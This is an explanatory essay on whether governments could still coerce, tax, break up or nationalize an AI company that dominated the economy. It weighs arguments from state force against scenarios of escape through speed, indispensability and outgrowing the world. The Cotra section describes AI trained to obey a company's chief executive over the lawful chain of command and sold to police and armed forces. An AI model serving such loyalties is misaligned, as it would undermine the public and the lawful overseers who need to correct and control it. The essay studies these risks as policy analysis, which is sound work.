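# Whether governments could still control an AI company that dominated the economy

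## What coercive power means and how large AI companies have become

Coercive power is the ability to make someone comply through force or penalties backed by force, such as taxes, fines, seizure and arrest. Governments routinely use it on companies, but it is less clear whether it would still work on an AI company that earned a large share of an economy's income. Some people who run AI companies are uneasy about where the industry is heading. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in an interview that power was concentrating in his industry "almost overnight, almost by accident", as Angelo reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (2026).

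No company in AI or any other industry is close to large enough to dominate the economy today, so any answer about whether governments could control one has to extrapolate from smaller companies and older cases.

### The force behind a tax bill

Discussions of coercive power usually start with the definition of a state that the German sociologist Max Weber gave in his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*. He defined it as a human community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a given territory. The monopoly is on deciding which force is legitimate. Other people still use force, either with the state's permission, as security guards and parents do, or in defiance of it, as robbers do. Whether the state's claim succeeds is a matter of fact and can change. The claim also applies only within the state's borders.

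Weber also defined power in general, much more broadly, as the probability that an actor can "carry out his own will despite resistance", a definition Stead and Hobbs quote in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. A company with no armed guards can have plenty of power in this sense. Stead and Hobbs point out that a company could dictate terms and resist regulation if it controlled AI infrastructure that governments and industries cannot do without. The company and the state would therefore have different kinds of power, and the company could win some disputes without ever matching the state's police.

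Most coercion by a modern state involves no visible force. If a company in the United States doesn't pay its taxes, the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, demands payment. If the company ignores the demand, the agency acquires a legal claim on everything the company owns, and after further notice it can order the company's bank to hand over the money in its accounts. A bank that refuses becomes liable for that sum. The agency can also seize and sell the company's property, and managers who wilfully evade the tax risk up to five years in prison. Armed officers get involved only at the end of this process, and companies pay long before then because they know it could end in force.

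Court orders work the same way, but judges have no officers of their own to enforce them. If a company disobeys an order to sell a subsidiary, a judge can fine it and jail the responsible managers until they comply. But the marshals who would arrest those managers belong to the Justice Department, which is part of the executive branch. A court's power over a company therefore depends on the executive branch being willing to enforce its rulings.

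Four coercive measures, or levers, matter most for a very large company:

- Taxation is a compulsory payment to the state, under rules set by law, for which the payer receives nothing specific in return.
- A break-up is an order that splits a company into separately owned businesses or makes it sell some of its parts.
- Expropriation is a state's compulsory taking of private property, with or without payment.
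- Nationalization brings a company into state ownership, by purchase or by expropriation.

An investor can own most of a company without controlling it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a company owned by the founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits, while a separate trust can elect a majority of the board. A government that bought Anthropic's ordinary shares on the stock exchange would therefore own most of the economic value but not control the company.

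### Four questions that people run together

"Could the government control such a company?" is really four questions, and they can have different answers.

1. Force: does the state have the physical means to make the company comply?
2. Law: does the law allow the state to use them in this way?
3. Cost: would using them cost the state more than it gains?
4. Will: do the people in office want to use them?

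The government has an army and the company does not, but that answers only the question of force. Evidence that a company has bought influence in the legislature bears on the current government's will to control it, but doesn't show what a less friendly government could do after the next election.

Whether a threat works depends on what the state would lose by carrying it out. A threat is credible when the other side expects the state to carry it out because doing so would leave the state better off than backing down. Suppose hospitals, banks and the armed forces all ran on one company's models. The company would have what later sections call indispensability, meaning that neither the state nor the economy could replace its services quickly without unbearable losses. Its managers might then reasonably doubt a threat to shut it down, no matter how many police officers were available to enforce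 it. A government may also lack the will to act because of capture, a condition in which the people who control the state's powers serve the company's interests or share them. A captured government may have every means of coercion and a clear legal right to use them, yet never do so.

The answers also depend on which state is trying to control the company. The host state is where a company has its headquarters and most of its staff and key assets, and every other state is a foreign state. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation with its head office in San Francisco, so its host state is the United States. A foreign government can fine the company's local subsidiary or bar its products from the local market, but it cannot send officers to San Francisco. For foreign states, even whether they could use force against the company is partly an open question. It could become an open question for the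 host state too if the company had enough mobility, meaning the ability to move assets, staff, profits or operations out of the state's reach.

### What there is to seize

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The weights are stored in a computer file, so anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a handful of companies can build.

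The main reason so few can is the price of compute, the chips and data centers that companies use to train and run their models. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within twelve months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Stead and Hobbs report that three other companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, control over two thirds of the world's AI compute. They also report that Nvidia, the American chip designer, made 83% of AI chip sales by value in early 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors.

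A government may be unable to find every copy of a model's weights, because files are easy to copy and hide. But the weights run in data centers, which are hard to copy or hide. The government may still be able to cut the power to those data centers or put pressure on the company's suppliers, provided the data centers and suppliers are within its territory.

### The companies beside the state

Anthropic's revenue in the three months to September 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Four such quarters would total about $68 billion. The company also publishes a higher "run rate", $81 billion at the end of October, which adds usage fees from the last 28 days times 13 to monthly subscription fees times 12 (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, 2026). The run rate is more recent,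 but one strong month can inflate it.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still privately held and publishes less. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to press reports summarized in Forlini's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (2026). OpenAI would not explain how it calculates the number, so it may not be closely comparable with Anthropic's.

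The two older companies are much bigger. Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of $127.6 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), though $96.3 billion of that came from the division that contains search, which long predates the current AI boom. On November 17, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its latest quarter.

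The US federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in revenue in fiscal year 2025. US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, was a little over $30 trillion, and world GDP is about $110 trillion.

| Company | Revenue, yearly pace | Relative to US federal revenue | Relative to US GDP | Relative to world GDP | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
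| Alphabet | $510 billion | 10% | 1.7% | 0.46% | about $3.6 trillion |
| Nvidia | $463 billion | 9% | 1.5% | 0.42% | $3.6 trillion |
| Anthropic | $68 billion | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.06% | nearly $2.2 trillion |
| OpenAI | $50 billion | 1% | 0.2% | 0.05% | $1.25 trillion (target) |

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19 and ended that day worth about $1.75 trillion, when Nvidia was worth $3.6 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By December 3 Anthropic had reached nearly $2.2 trillion, as ABC Bourse reported in *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026). Nvidia's shares fell 8% the next day. The market value given for OpenAI is the reduced valuation it has been seeking from private investors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Alphabet's is an estimate based on its mid-November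 share price and a share count inferred from its earnings per share.

A company's market value is investors' guess about all its future profits, so comparing it with one year's GDP is not very informative. Market value does give a rough idea of what buying the company would cost. Buying Anthropic at its December price would take about two fifths of a year's federal revenue, before any premium to persuade shareholders to sell.

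The revenue figures also cannot be added together, because Anthropic pays Google for computing power and Google buys chips from Nvidia, so some of the same dollars appear in three rows. All four companies also sell abroad, so the US GDP column compares sizes and does not measure shares of American output.

*Extreme power concentration*, an article from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, makes the common claim that no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP, which suggests that economic power is still dispersed. It divides the revenue of Walmart, the company with the largest sales, by world GDP ($680 billion over $110 trillion, or about 0.6%). The conclusion is right, but revenue and GDP measure different things. GDP counts value added, which is a company's sales minus what it pays other businesses for goods and services. Walmart spends about three quarters of its revenue on the goods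 it resells, so its value added is at most about $170 billion, or 0.15% of world GDP. The correction matters for AI developers as well. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter after a surge in computing costs, and a company that passes so much of its income on to suppliers adds far less to GDP than its revenue suggests.

### How large is dominant?

From here on, an economically dominant AI company means one that earns or controls, through AI, so large a share of an economy that no rival company can constrain it. This definition sets no exact percentage, but a tenth of the host state's output, measured as value added, is a reasonable lower mark. In the United States that would be about $3 trillion a year, roughly six times Alphabet's revenue and more than half of what the federal government collects. At the upper extreme, 80,000 Hours considers a company or country that outgrows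 the rest of the world combined, and estimates that it would have to start with more than half of world GDP. Such a share is more plausible if AI could do most human work, since about half of world GDP now goes to pay for labor.

Anthropic's revenue would have to grow about 44-fold to reach even $3 trillion. Compounding at last summer's rate of 47% a quarter, it would get there in only two and a half years, but this is a poor forecast. Quarterly growth had already fallen from 144% the quarter before, and the company warns that its run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply. OpenAI's revenue has barely moved since September.

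Rivals also still constrain the leading AI developers, so by that measure none is currently dominant. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters, and Forlini describes OpenAI as under pressure from Anthropic, Google and Amazon.

Informed people disagree about what would happen if an AI company became dominant, and their answers fall into three broad views. One view is that the state could still control the company by force, because the company's buildings, staff and bank accounts all lie in some state's territory and it has no army to defend them. Another is that the company could escape control by ensuring that punishing it would do too much harm, by moving out of reach, or by winning over the officials who would have to act. A third is that seizure by the state is the greater danger, since a government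 that took over such a company would add the most capable AI to the police and armed forces it already commands.

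## The view that force decides

The strongest case that the state would keep the last word over even a dominant AI company has four steps:

1. A company's property and contracts have value only because the state enforces them. Without courts and police, customers could stop paying and anyone could walk into the company's data centers.
2. The company's staff and machines are on the state's territory, where its officers can reach them.
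3. The state starts with far more force than the company and can watch it grow, so it can act before the company is able to resist.
4. No state puts up with a rival on its own territory. Once a company begins to look like one, the state will make it obey or destroy it.

The prediction in the last step needs its own support, and people who hold this view mostly defend it by comparing AI to nuclear weapons.

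### Thompson's two options

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, made this argument in March 2026, just after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to lift two limits on military use of its models. His article *Anthropic and Alignment* begins with international law, which he calls fake because nobody is strong enough to enforce it against states. He argues that a state's options depend on its own force and its opponents'. The United States could bomb Iran, but it can't do the same to North Korea because North Korea already has nuclear weapons.

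Amodei had recently said that selling advanced AI chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson took the comparison literally. He argued that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have a strong incentive to destroy it. The closer AI comes to nuclear weapons in importance, the more this applies to an AI company. Thompson concluded that unless Anthropic accepted a subservient position and left decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the President, the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei. He didn't think current models were powerful enough to rival the military, but his argument was about where they were heading.

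Some readers took the essay as a defense of the government. In an interview published a few days later (The a16z Show's *Ben Thompson*, 2026), Thompson said it was "not a normative article" and that he regretted not saying so in the essay. When he called an independent AI company intolerable, he meant intolerable to people with power. He thinks property rights rest on force, just as taxes do, and that nobody should assume they'll survive very powerful AI unchanged.

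Thompson's disclaimer covers only part of what he wrote. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, objected that Thompson slips from predicting what powerful actors do to prescribing what everyone else should accept (Wiblin (2026)). Thompson does end the essay by telling Anthropic to align itself with reality, and in the interview he spoke of his "prescription" that the company give in. But his prediction could be right even if his advice is bad, and only the prediction bears on whether a state could control such a company.

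The force may also come from a foreign state. Thompson argued that China has a reason to leave Taiwan alone as long as it needs chips from TSMC. If the United States cuts China off from those chips while American AI becomes as powerful as nuclear weapons, China would have much less to lose by destroying TSMC's factories. An AI company could therefore lose its chip supply to a foreign attack even if it were on excellent terms with its host state.

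### The monopoly of force

The economist Noah Smith reached the same conclusion from the state's monopoly on force, in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* If a private militia could defeat a state, he argues, that state could no longer make laws or keep anyone safe, which is why American law restricts the weapons citizens may own. One nuclear bomb wouldn't defeat the US military, but its owner could destroy a city before anyone could intervene. Many people in the AI industry expect frontier AI to become at least as powerful as a nuclear bomb. Smith thinks a company that insists on full control of such AI is in effect asking to own nuclear weapons. If it alone controlled a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, its chief executive would be "the Emperor of Earth", whether or not he wanted to be. If several companies each controlled one, their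 chief executives would be warlords and governments would be subordinate to them.

Smith is a friend of Amodei and dislikes how the administration behaved. He quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who argued that the Pentagon should simply have canceled Anthropic's contract. Ball wrote that by threatening the company's survival, the Pentagon told every American business that it could keep its property only until the government wanted it. Smith replies that neither law nor property rights can settle the matter. He says AI companies can only try to overthrow the nation-state or submit to it, and he recommends submitting.

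However, a company can submit to the state without giving up much. A state can keep its monopoly on legitimate force, in Weber's sense, while private companies make weapons with its permission. Lockheed Martin builds missiles for the US armed forces, and private contractors assemble American nuclear warheads in government-owned plants. An AI company that held a license and let inspectors in would leave the monopoly intact, even if it were enormously rich and very good at avoiding taxes. Smith's argument could therefore be correct without settling how much control the government would have.

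### Private and government projects compared

Forethought, an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares companies with governments directly in its research note *AGI and World Government* (2026). The note is about who might end up ruling the world after building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Whoever builds AGI first decides whose instructions it follows. If it then improves itself quickly into superintelligence, the project that built it could gain such a lead over everyone else that the project becomes a de facto world government.

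The project could belong to a private company, a single government or a group of governments. The note ranks the company as least likely to end up in that position. Its government starts with far greater hard power, can monitor what the company is doing, and can seize it or threaten to once it is clearly becoming extremely powerful. A government's own project has no domestic authority above it, but other countries might still restrain it, and get access to the weights, by threatening war or withholding parts that chipmakers need. A group of governments would be harder to restrain because it would have more force and might include the whole chip supply chain.

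The note is a self-described work in progress, and its ranking doesn't include probabilities. World government is also a very high bar, since a company could fall far short of it and still be too important to punish, or have enough allies in the legislature that nobody tries to punish it.

### Would economic dominance provoke the state?

Thompson, Smith and Forethought all expect the state to act when a company threatens to rival its military power. But a company could earn a tenth of a country's income without posing that threat. It might sell accounting, drug design and customer service, obey every court order, and fight its tax bills only through lawyers. Those who argue from force need another reason to expect the government to move against such a company.

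Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the US military, predicted in March 2026 that the government would nationalize AI companies' technology if the companies took everyone's white-collar jobs and also refused to help the military. Wilkins reports in *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* that Elon Musk called this a good point. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had long thought it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though that didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory.

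Karp didn't say when nationalization would happen or what form it would take. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* points out that the word can obscure as much as it clarifies. A government could remove Amodei or ruin Anthropic, as Thompson imagines, without owning any shares.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a similar prediction without the military element. If a few models captured all the economic value, he wrote, "the political economy will simply not tolerate it", and he compared this with the way outsourcing hollowed out industrial regions. In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* (June 2026), Thompson replied that the outsourcing went ahead anyway. This is a good reason to doubt both Nadella and Karp, because voters and politicians put up with severe economic damage for decades, so anger about lost jobs may not be enough to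 make a government act.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States once took complete control of a technology because of its military power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it ownership of all fissile material in the country, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. The commission also owned the plants that produced this material, apart from small research facilities. The Act barred patents on atomic weapons and made it a crime to disclose restricted information about them.

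But the government had almost no private property to take. It had paid for the bomb through the wartime Manhattan Project, and companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide had run its plants under contract. No shareholders owned the plutonium, and no hospitals or banks depended on it. The Act shows how a state treats a dangerous technology it already owns, but taking one from a company with millions of customers is much harder.

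Private companies developed AI, a difference Thompson himself raised in The a16z Show interview. He attributed it to cost. Robert Noyce, a founder of Intel, decided early on that the company would sell chips to the government but wouldn't design them for it. The consumer and business market was far larger, and designing for it would improve the chips faster than any government contract would. The same reasoning applies to AI, where capital spending is approaching a trillion dollars a year and pays off only if companies can sell to everyone. The government is one customer among many, and everyone involved is used to thinking of the models as private property. Thompson added that model weights are harder to track than fissile material.

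Later history also weakens the comparison. In 1954, once nuclear power looked commercially useful, Congress let private companies own reactors under license, and ten years later it let them own the fuel. It kept control through licensing and inspection. AI already has far more commercial uses than nuclear power had then. Smith similarly argues that although a car can kill a crowd of people, nobody regulates cars like guns because that would devastate the economy.

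The nuclear comparison is therefore a good reason to expect that a government would want control over very powerful AI. It is much less useful for judging whether the government could take control from a company that already had it, or what losses that would involve.

### Stopping a company and making use of it

A government can stop an AI company's products quickly. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, and Anthropic withdrew them for everyone. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes this as withdrawing a technology worldwide by secret letter. But blocking a model doesn't give the government a better one. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), pointed out that developers recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay reduces the money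 available to build frontier models.

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier AI developer, considers what might happen if a government went further. The essay assumes that the government can always change the law to get what it wants, and examines what that would leave it with. In the scenario, the government first forces Anthropic to hand over an existing model on its terms, but the model falls behind the best ones within a quarter. The government then gets the newest model, which refuses some military tasks because training has built the refusals into its weights, so the government compels the company to retrain the model without them.

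Anthropic complies, but slowly. Staff stop working late, and three or four crucial researchers leave within a month. Many researchers are already rich, and California doesn't enforce agreements that would keep them from joining a competitor. Investors start to worry that the government will requisition the company's technology, and the company struggles to pay for the computing power it has promised to buy. The government guarantees those payments in return for board seats and more classified work, which slows development further. Customers gradually leave, and by the time the government controls the company, it is no longer at the frontier.

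The scenario is a thought experiment. The essay's best real evidence is Meta, which hired leading researchers from competitors for tens of millions of dollars each and still hadn't rejoined the leading developers when jhallard wrote. If money and talented people weren't enough for Meta, a government that seized a company's offices and computers might not get much either. On the other hand, Anthropic's high market value after two clashes with the government suggests that investors haven't been scared off as the scenario predicts. But the government hadn't forced Anthropic to remove a model's refusals, the demand that drives out the researchers in jhallard's story.

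Defenders of the argument from force can reply that the state doesn't need to gain anything useful. Destroying the company is one of Thompson's options, and it removes the rival. They can also say that the threat of destruction would usually be enough, since a company that expected to lose everything would obey before the state carried it out.

This second reply works better for some demands than for others, because a threat is most effective when the government can specify what it wants and check whether it got it. Officials can check whether a company has paid a tax or sold a subsidiary, but they can't easily tell whether its researchers are doing their best work or whether a slow project is slow on purpose. Force is therefore better suited to taxing or breaking up an AI company than to running one. The reply about destruction has a different weakness. In March 2026 the Pentagon could turn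 to OpenAI, but an economically dominant company would have no comparable rival, and destroying it would do far more harm.

### Courts, Congress and the people who carry out orders

The order against Anthropic came from the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, and Thompson noted in Stratechery that it seemed to go further than the law allowed, yet in his two options he treats the US government as a single actor. Hegseth wanted to bar military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, which would have cut the company off from the cloud providers that host its models. The law covered only work done under government contracts, so Amazon could keep hosting the models for other customers. Wiblin argued that a company that resists such an order can win in court and set a precedent that protects the whole industry. Courts have since ruled both for and against the government over its actions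 against Anthropic.

Those who believe that force decides will answer that judges can't enforce their own rulings. Thompson says that rights last only while people agree to respect them, and that those who successfully use violence have the final say. But a government's force also depends on people's agreement. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in 1741 that the governed always outnumber their governors, so governors have only opinion to support them. Soldiers and marshals obey partly because they think their orders are lawful, so a court can weaken the force behind an order by declaring it unlawful.

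Wiblin also doubted that fear of a rival power explained the Pentagon's behavior. A government that thought AI companies were building something like private nuclear weapons would presumably act against the whole industry, ask Congress for new laws, and try to keep AI researchers on its side. Instead, the government punished a single company over a contract, and it accepted the same conditions for ending a contract from OpenAI that it had found intolerable from Anthropic. If Wiblin is right, the dispute shows that the government was willing to hurt an AI company, but it isn't good evidence that states recognize and crush their rivals.

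After the June clash, Thompson wrote in Stratechery that he had already explained why conflict was inevitable. If the current model wasn't powerful enough to justify drastic action, he said, the next one would be, or the one after that. This makes his prediction very hard to refute, because any clash confirms it and the absence of one can mean that the models aren't strong enough yet. A proper test would need a government that believed AI was as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and Thompson would be wrong if that government still left a private company with the final say.

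### How long the state's advantage lasts

Everyone who makes this argument accepts that it holds only for a limited time. Forethought suggests that the first project to build superintelligence might quickly raise its own army and disarm every other military power without bloodshed, so its ranking of companies as the least likely rulers depends on the government stepping in before then. Smith predicts that states will try to seize frontier AI once it looks likely to become a weapon of mass destruction, but he doesn't claim that they will succeed, and he thinks a company already in sole control of a superintelligence would be more powerful than them.

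The best reply from those who hold this view is that governments will have plenty of warning. Data centers are huge and visible, and executives such as Amodei keep telling the public how powerful their models will become. But a government most needs to know what a company's unreleased models can do, and it can't learn that from the company's buildings or revenue. Forethought expects a government to intervene in any private project that gets close to AGI, but to do so in haste.

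## The view that a leading company could escape state control

The argument from force works only if the government acts in time, and a company could outgrow the state's advantage while officials were still deciding whether there was a problem. People who fear this describe four routes of escape: speed (gaining power faster than the government reacts), indispensability, mobility and capture.

The other routes are easier if the company rises quickly. A government with ten years' notice can find a second supplier, close tax loopholes and replace officials who have grown too friendly with the company, but it can do very little of this in six months.

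### How a lead of months could become decisive

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, that AI could act so quickly that only other AI can keep up. She compares this to police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already need AI models to patch vulnerabilities in time because other models find them so quickly. She expects that auditors may need AI to catch AI-run fraud, and that governments may need police drones if intelligent drones can hunt down anyone anywhere. Eventually, every army would depend on AI to protect it from other armies' AI.

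As long as several companies sell models of about the same quality, a government can buy its protection from another company. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the past couple of years. But if AI did most of the work of improving AI, progress would be much faster, and a lead of a few months would be a much larger gap in capability.

A rough calculation shows how much further ahead a three-month lead would put a company if AI progress sped up. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, and the best score on it has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a three-month lead equals about 3.5 points. If AI made progress ten times faster, it would equal about 35. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives scores of 127 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 149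 for o3, which was released eleven months later. The leader would therefore be further ahead of its nearest rival than o3 was ahead of GPT-4o. The rival would also speed up once its own AI was good enough, and might never fall more than three months behind, but nobody could match the leader during those three months.

Cotra sees two ways the company could use such a lead against the government. It might train its AI to put the chief executive's orders or the company's values ahead of the ordinary chain of command, then sell it to the police and the armed forces, who would have no adequate substitute. She compares this to a government run by foreign double agents. Or the company might keep its best models to itself and use them to develop weapons that could threaten the US military. It could reach either position well before it earned a tenth of the country's income, so a government that watched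 only revenue and market share might miss the danger.

One obvious defense is to keep several companies level with each other. Cotra doubts that anyone could engineer this precisely, and a tighter race would leave less time to make sure that the AI itself doesn't escape human control. She is more interested in two legal requirements:

- AI companies would have to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants to buy it.
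- AI companies would have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training them otherwise.

The sales requirement would prevent a company from hoarding its best model, but customers would only get access to the model, while the company would keep the weights and could reserve most of its compute for its own projects. The requirement would also clash with other policies, such as the US government's June 2026 order that Anthropic keep its newest models away from foreigners. Training models to obey the law would protect a police force that depends on them, but it wouldn't stop a company from using them to do legal things, such as buying up data centers or lobbying Congress. Cotra says that both requirements need a third party to verify compliance, which would be demanding, because the verifier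 would have to know which models a company runs internally and how it trained them.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A company might also become too powerful to control even if it builds no weapons. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Davidson, 2025) mostly discusses countries but also analyzes the case of a single company.

The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might get a temporary lead by being the first to automate AI research, then extend that lead by buying most of the world's AI compute, lobbying for favorable rules or sabotaging its rivals with cyberattacks. The monopoly would give it nearly all of the world's high-quality intellectual labor. But an economy also needs factories, machines and power plants, so the company would need more physical capital than the rest of the world combined to outproduce it.

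Davidson puts the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion, or four times world GDP. A company could not buy that much, even at $1 trillion a year, so it would have to build machines that build more machines. In his example, the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months before a rival catches up in AI. If its capital doubles every month, it ends up with $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world has.

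Davidson calls this assumption generous. Recently, countries have taken roughly 30 years to double their output, and his own estimate is that physical capital would take about a year to double after AGI. Since $1 trillion has to double about 8.6 times to reach $400 trillion, the doubling time matters enormously:

| Time for capital to double | Time to pass $400 trillion, starting with $1 trillion | Starting with $10 trillion |
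|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9 months | 5 months |
| 3 months | 2.2 years | 1.3 years |
| 6 months | 4.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 1 year | 8.6 years | 5.3 years |

With a one-year doubling time, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months, and the state would have almost nine years to act. Starting with ten times as much money would save the company only a little over three doublings. These figures assume that the rest of the world's economy does not grow, though ordinary growth of 3% a year would delay the company by only a few months. But if a rival got equally good AI after two years, the rival's factories would also start doubling every year, and the leader might never outgrow the rest of the world.

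Davidson later amended the example. He now thinks the relevant AI is the kind that would exist just after a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves its own algorithms without needing more chips. That AI would be much more capable than the first AGI and might design machines that copy themselves much faster. He therefore considers it more plausible that a company could outgrow the world, which he had previously judged unlikely but "surprisingly plausible".

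The amendment weakens the reassuring nine-year figure, but the company would still have to get past the government several times:

- While it builds its monopoly, it has to obtain most of the world's AI compute. A handful of large technology companies own most of that compute, so the purchases would be hard to hide, and a government could block them.
- To get its first $1 trillion of physical capital, it needs land, electricity and building permits. The whole AI industry now spends almost that much on capital in a year.
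- While its capital is doubling, its factories have to stand on some state's territory. Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the United States, because most of the world's workers and factories are there, so several governments could each seize a part.

Even in the monthly version, the company is smaller than its host state for most of the scenario. If Davidson's ratio of four between physical capital and GDP also holds for the United States, the country has about $120 trillion of physical capital, which the company passes only in the seventh month. Davidson adds that the government would have very strong national security reasons to intervene, because the company could convert its industrial strength into military strength.

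The danger is that officials could misjudge how quickly they need to act. After five months the company has $32 trillion, which is 8% of what everyone else has. A legislature might reasonably schedule hearings at that point, but four months later the company has more than the rest of the world combined. Appeals in an ordinary court case could easily take longer than that. Governments can act faster, as the June order against Anthropic showed, but someone has to decide to give the order. Meanwhile, in Davidson's scenario, the company is lobbying hard, fighting antitrust cases and trying to make the government too dependent on its services.

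### Escape velocity

*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* (2026) argues that an actor can dominate if it passes a threshold of self-sustaining power before the actors it threatens can recognize the danger, coordinate and use their combined power against it. The essay calls this threshold escape velocity. The outcome depends on how much power the leader has and how fast it is gaining more, and on how strong its opponents would be together and how readily they would combine.

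Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan each succeeded at first because they moved faster than their enemies could organize, and failed once their expansion slowed and gave those enemies time. Even bitter ideological opponents like the United States and the Soviet Union fought together against Germany. By the same logic, a company that took ten years to reach superintelligence would be much less likely to dominate than one that took three.

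These examples apply better to rival companies and foreign states than to the host state. Napoleon's enemies had to negotiate alliances with each other before they could stop him. The US government doesn't need an ally to arrest an executive in San Francisco or cut the power to a data center in Texas. But its agencies, courts and Congress still have to coordinate, and they can take months just to agree that a problem exists. The host state therefore still has a disadvantage, but a smaller one than the essay's historical examples suggest.

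The essay cites early signs of a coalition forming against Anthropic. Meta started a price war, and the largest AI companies jointly supported open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign an open letter led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. But companies also cut prices and sign letters for ordinary commercial reasons, and Nvidia can sell more chips if more people run models. The essay also presents the US government's disputes with Anthropic as resistance to a shift in the balance of power, and Anthropic's ability to prevail in them as a sign that this resistance may fail. The disputes are weak evidence either way, since courts have ruled both for and against the company.

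A reader of the essay suggested that the leader might also have an advantage because its AIs, whether copies of one AI or several different ones, might cooperate much better than people do, or than AIs from competing companies. Large organizations have always lost some efficiency as they grew, because their members have different goals and must spend time coordinating. An AI company might not face that limit, and the essay's author agreed that this would make a single dominant company more likely.

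### What Amodei did and didn't say

The essay responded to a public argument about Anthropic's ambitions. In August 2026 Gavin Baker, who manages the investment firm Atreides Management, said on the *All-In* podcast that several people he trusted had told him Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?* quotes him. Baker didn't say he had heard this from Amodei.

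Sholto Douglas, who works at Anthropic, called the claim "completely false" in an August 14 post cited by the newsletter writers Harry and Anthony. Anthropic's chief communications officer called it "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Baker thanked Douglas for the correction, but said that many serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the story and believed it because it matched Amodei's public messages.

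Amodei then replied at length that AI has a built-in tendency to concentrate power and that regulation isn't the cause. He argued that models improve predictably as developers spend more on compute, so whoever has the most compute has a large advantage. Open-weight models help only somewhat, he argued, because people still need chips to run them. Kahn reports that Amodei distinguished this from saying that only one or a few companies would exist in the future. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who co-hosts the podcast, pointed out that Amodei hadn't directly addressed the remark Baker attributed to him.

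A second-hand report that the company flatly denies is poor evidence of what Amodei believes. The essay on escape velocity still assumes that some people at Anthropic expect a single company to dominate. Even a genuine quotation would only show that a chief executive had high hopes for his company. Amodei's published claim is more useful, because he is well informed and the claim doesn't make his industry look good. It implies that a few companies could become very powerful, but not that one could escape state control.

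Amodei also wants rules that slow down the most advanced models without constraining companies that are catching up. If such rules worked, they would shrink the lead that Cotra worries about. But she also thinks a closer race leaves less time for safety work, so the rules would reduce that time unless they slowed the leaders enough to make up for it.

### Is anyone pulling away?

The argument from speed depends on one company accelerating while its rivals fall behind. Revenue is the most visible evidence of acceleration. Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026, or about 39% a month. It reached $65 billion in August, according to Kahn, and $81 billion by the end of October, as monthly growth slowed to about 11% and then about 9%. According to the escape velocity essay, Amodei has said that revenue on the scale of a trillion dollars was possible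 within one or two years. From its October level, Anthropic would get there in under eight months if it grew 39% a month, but would need almost two and a half years at 9%. The company expects growth to keep slowing.

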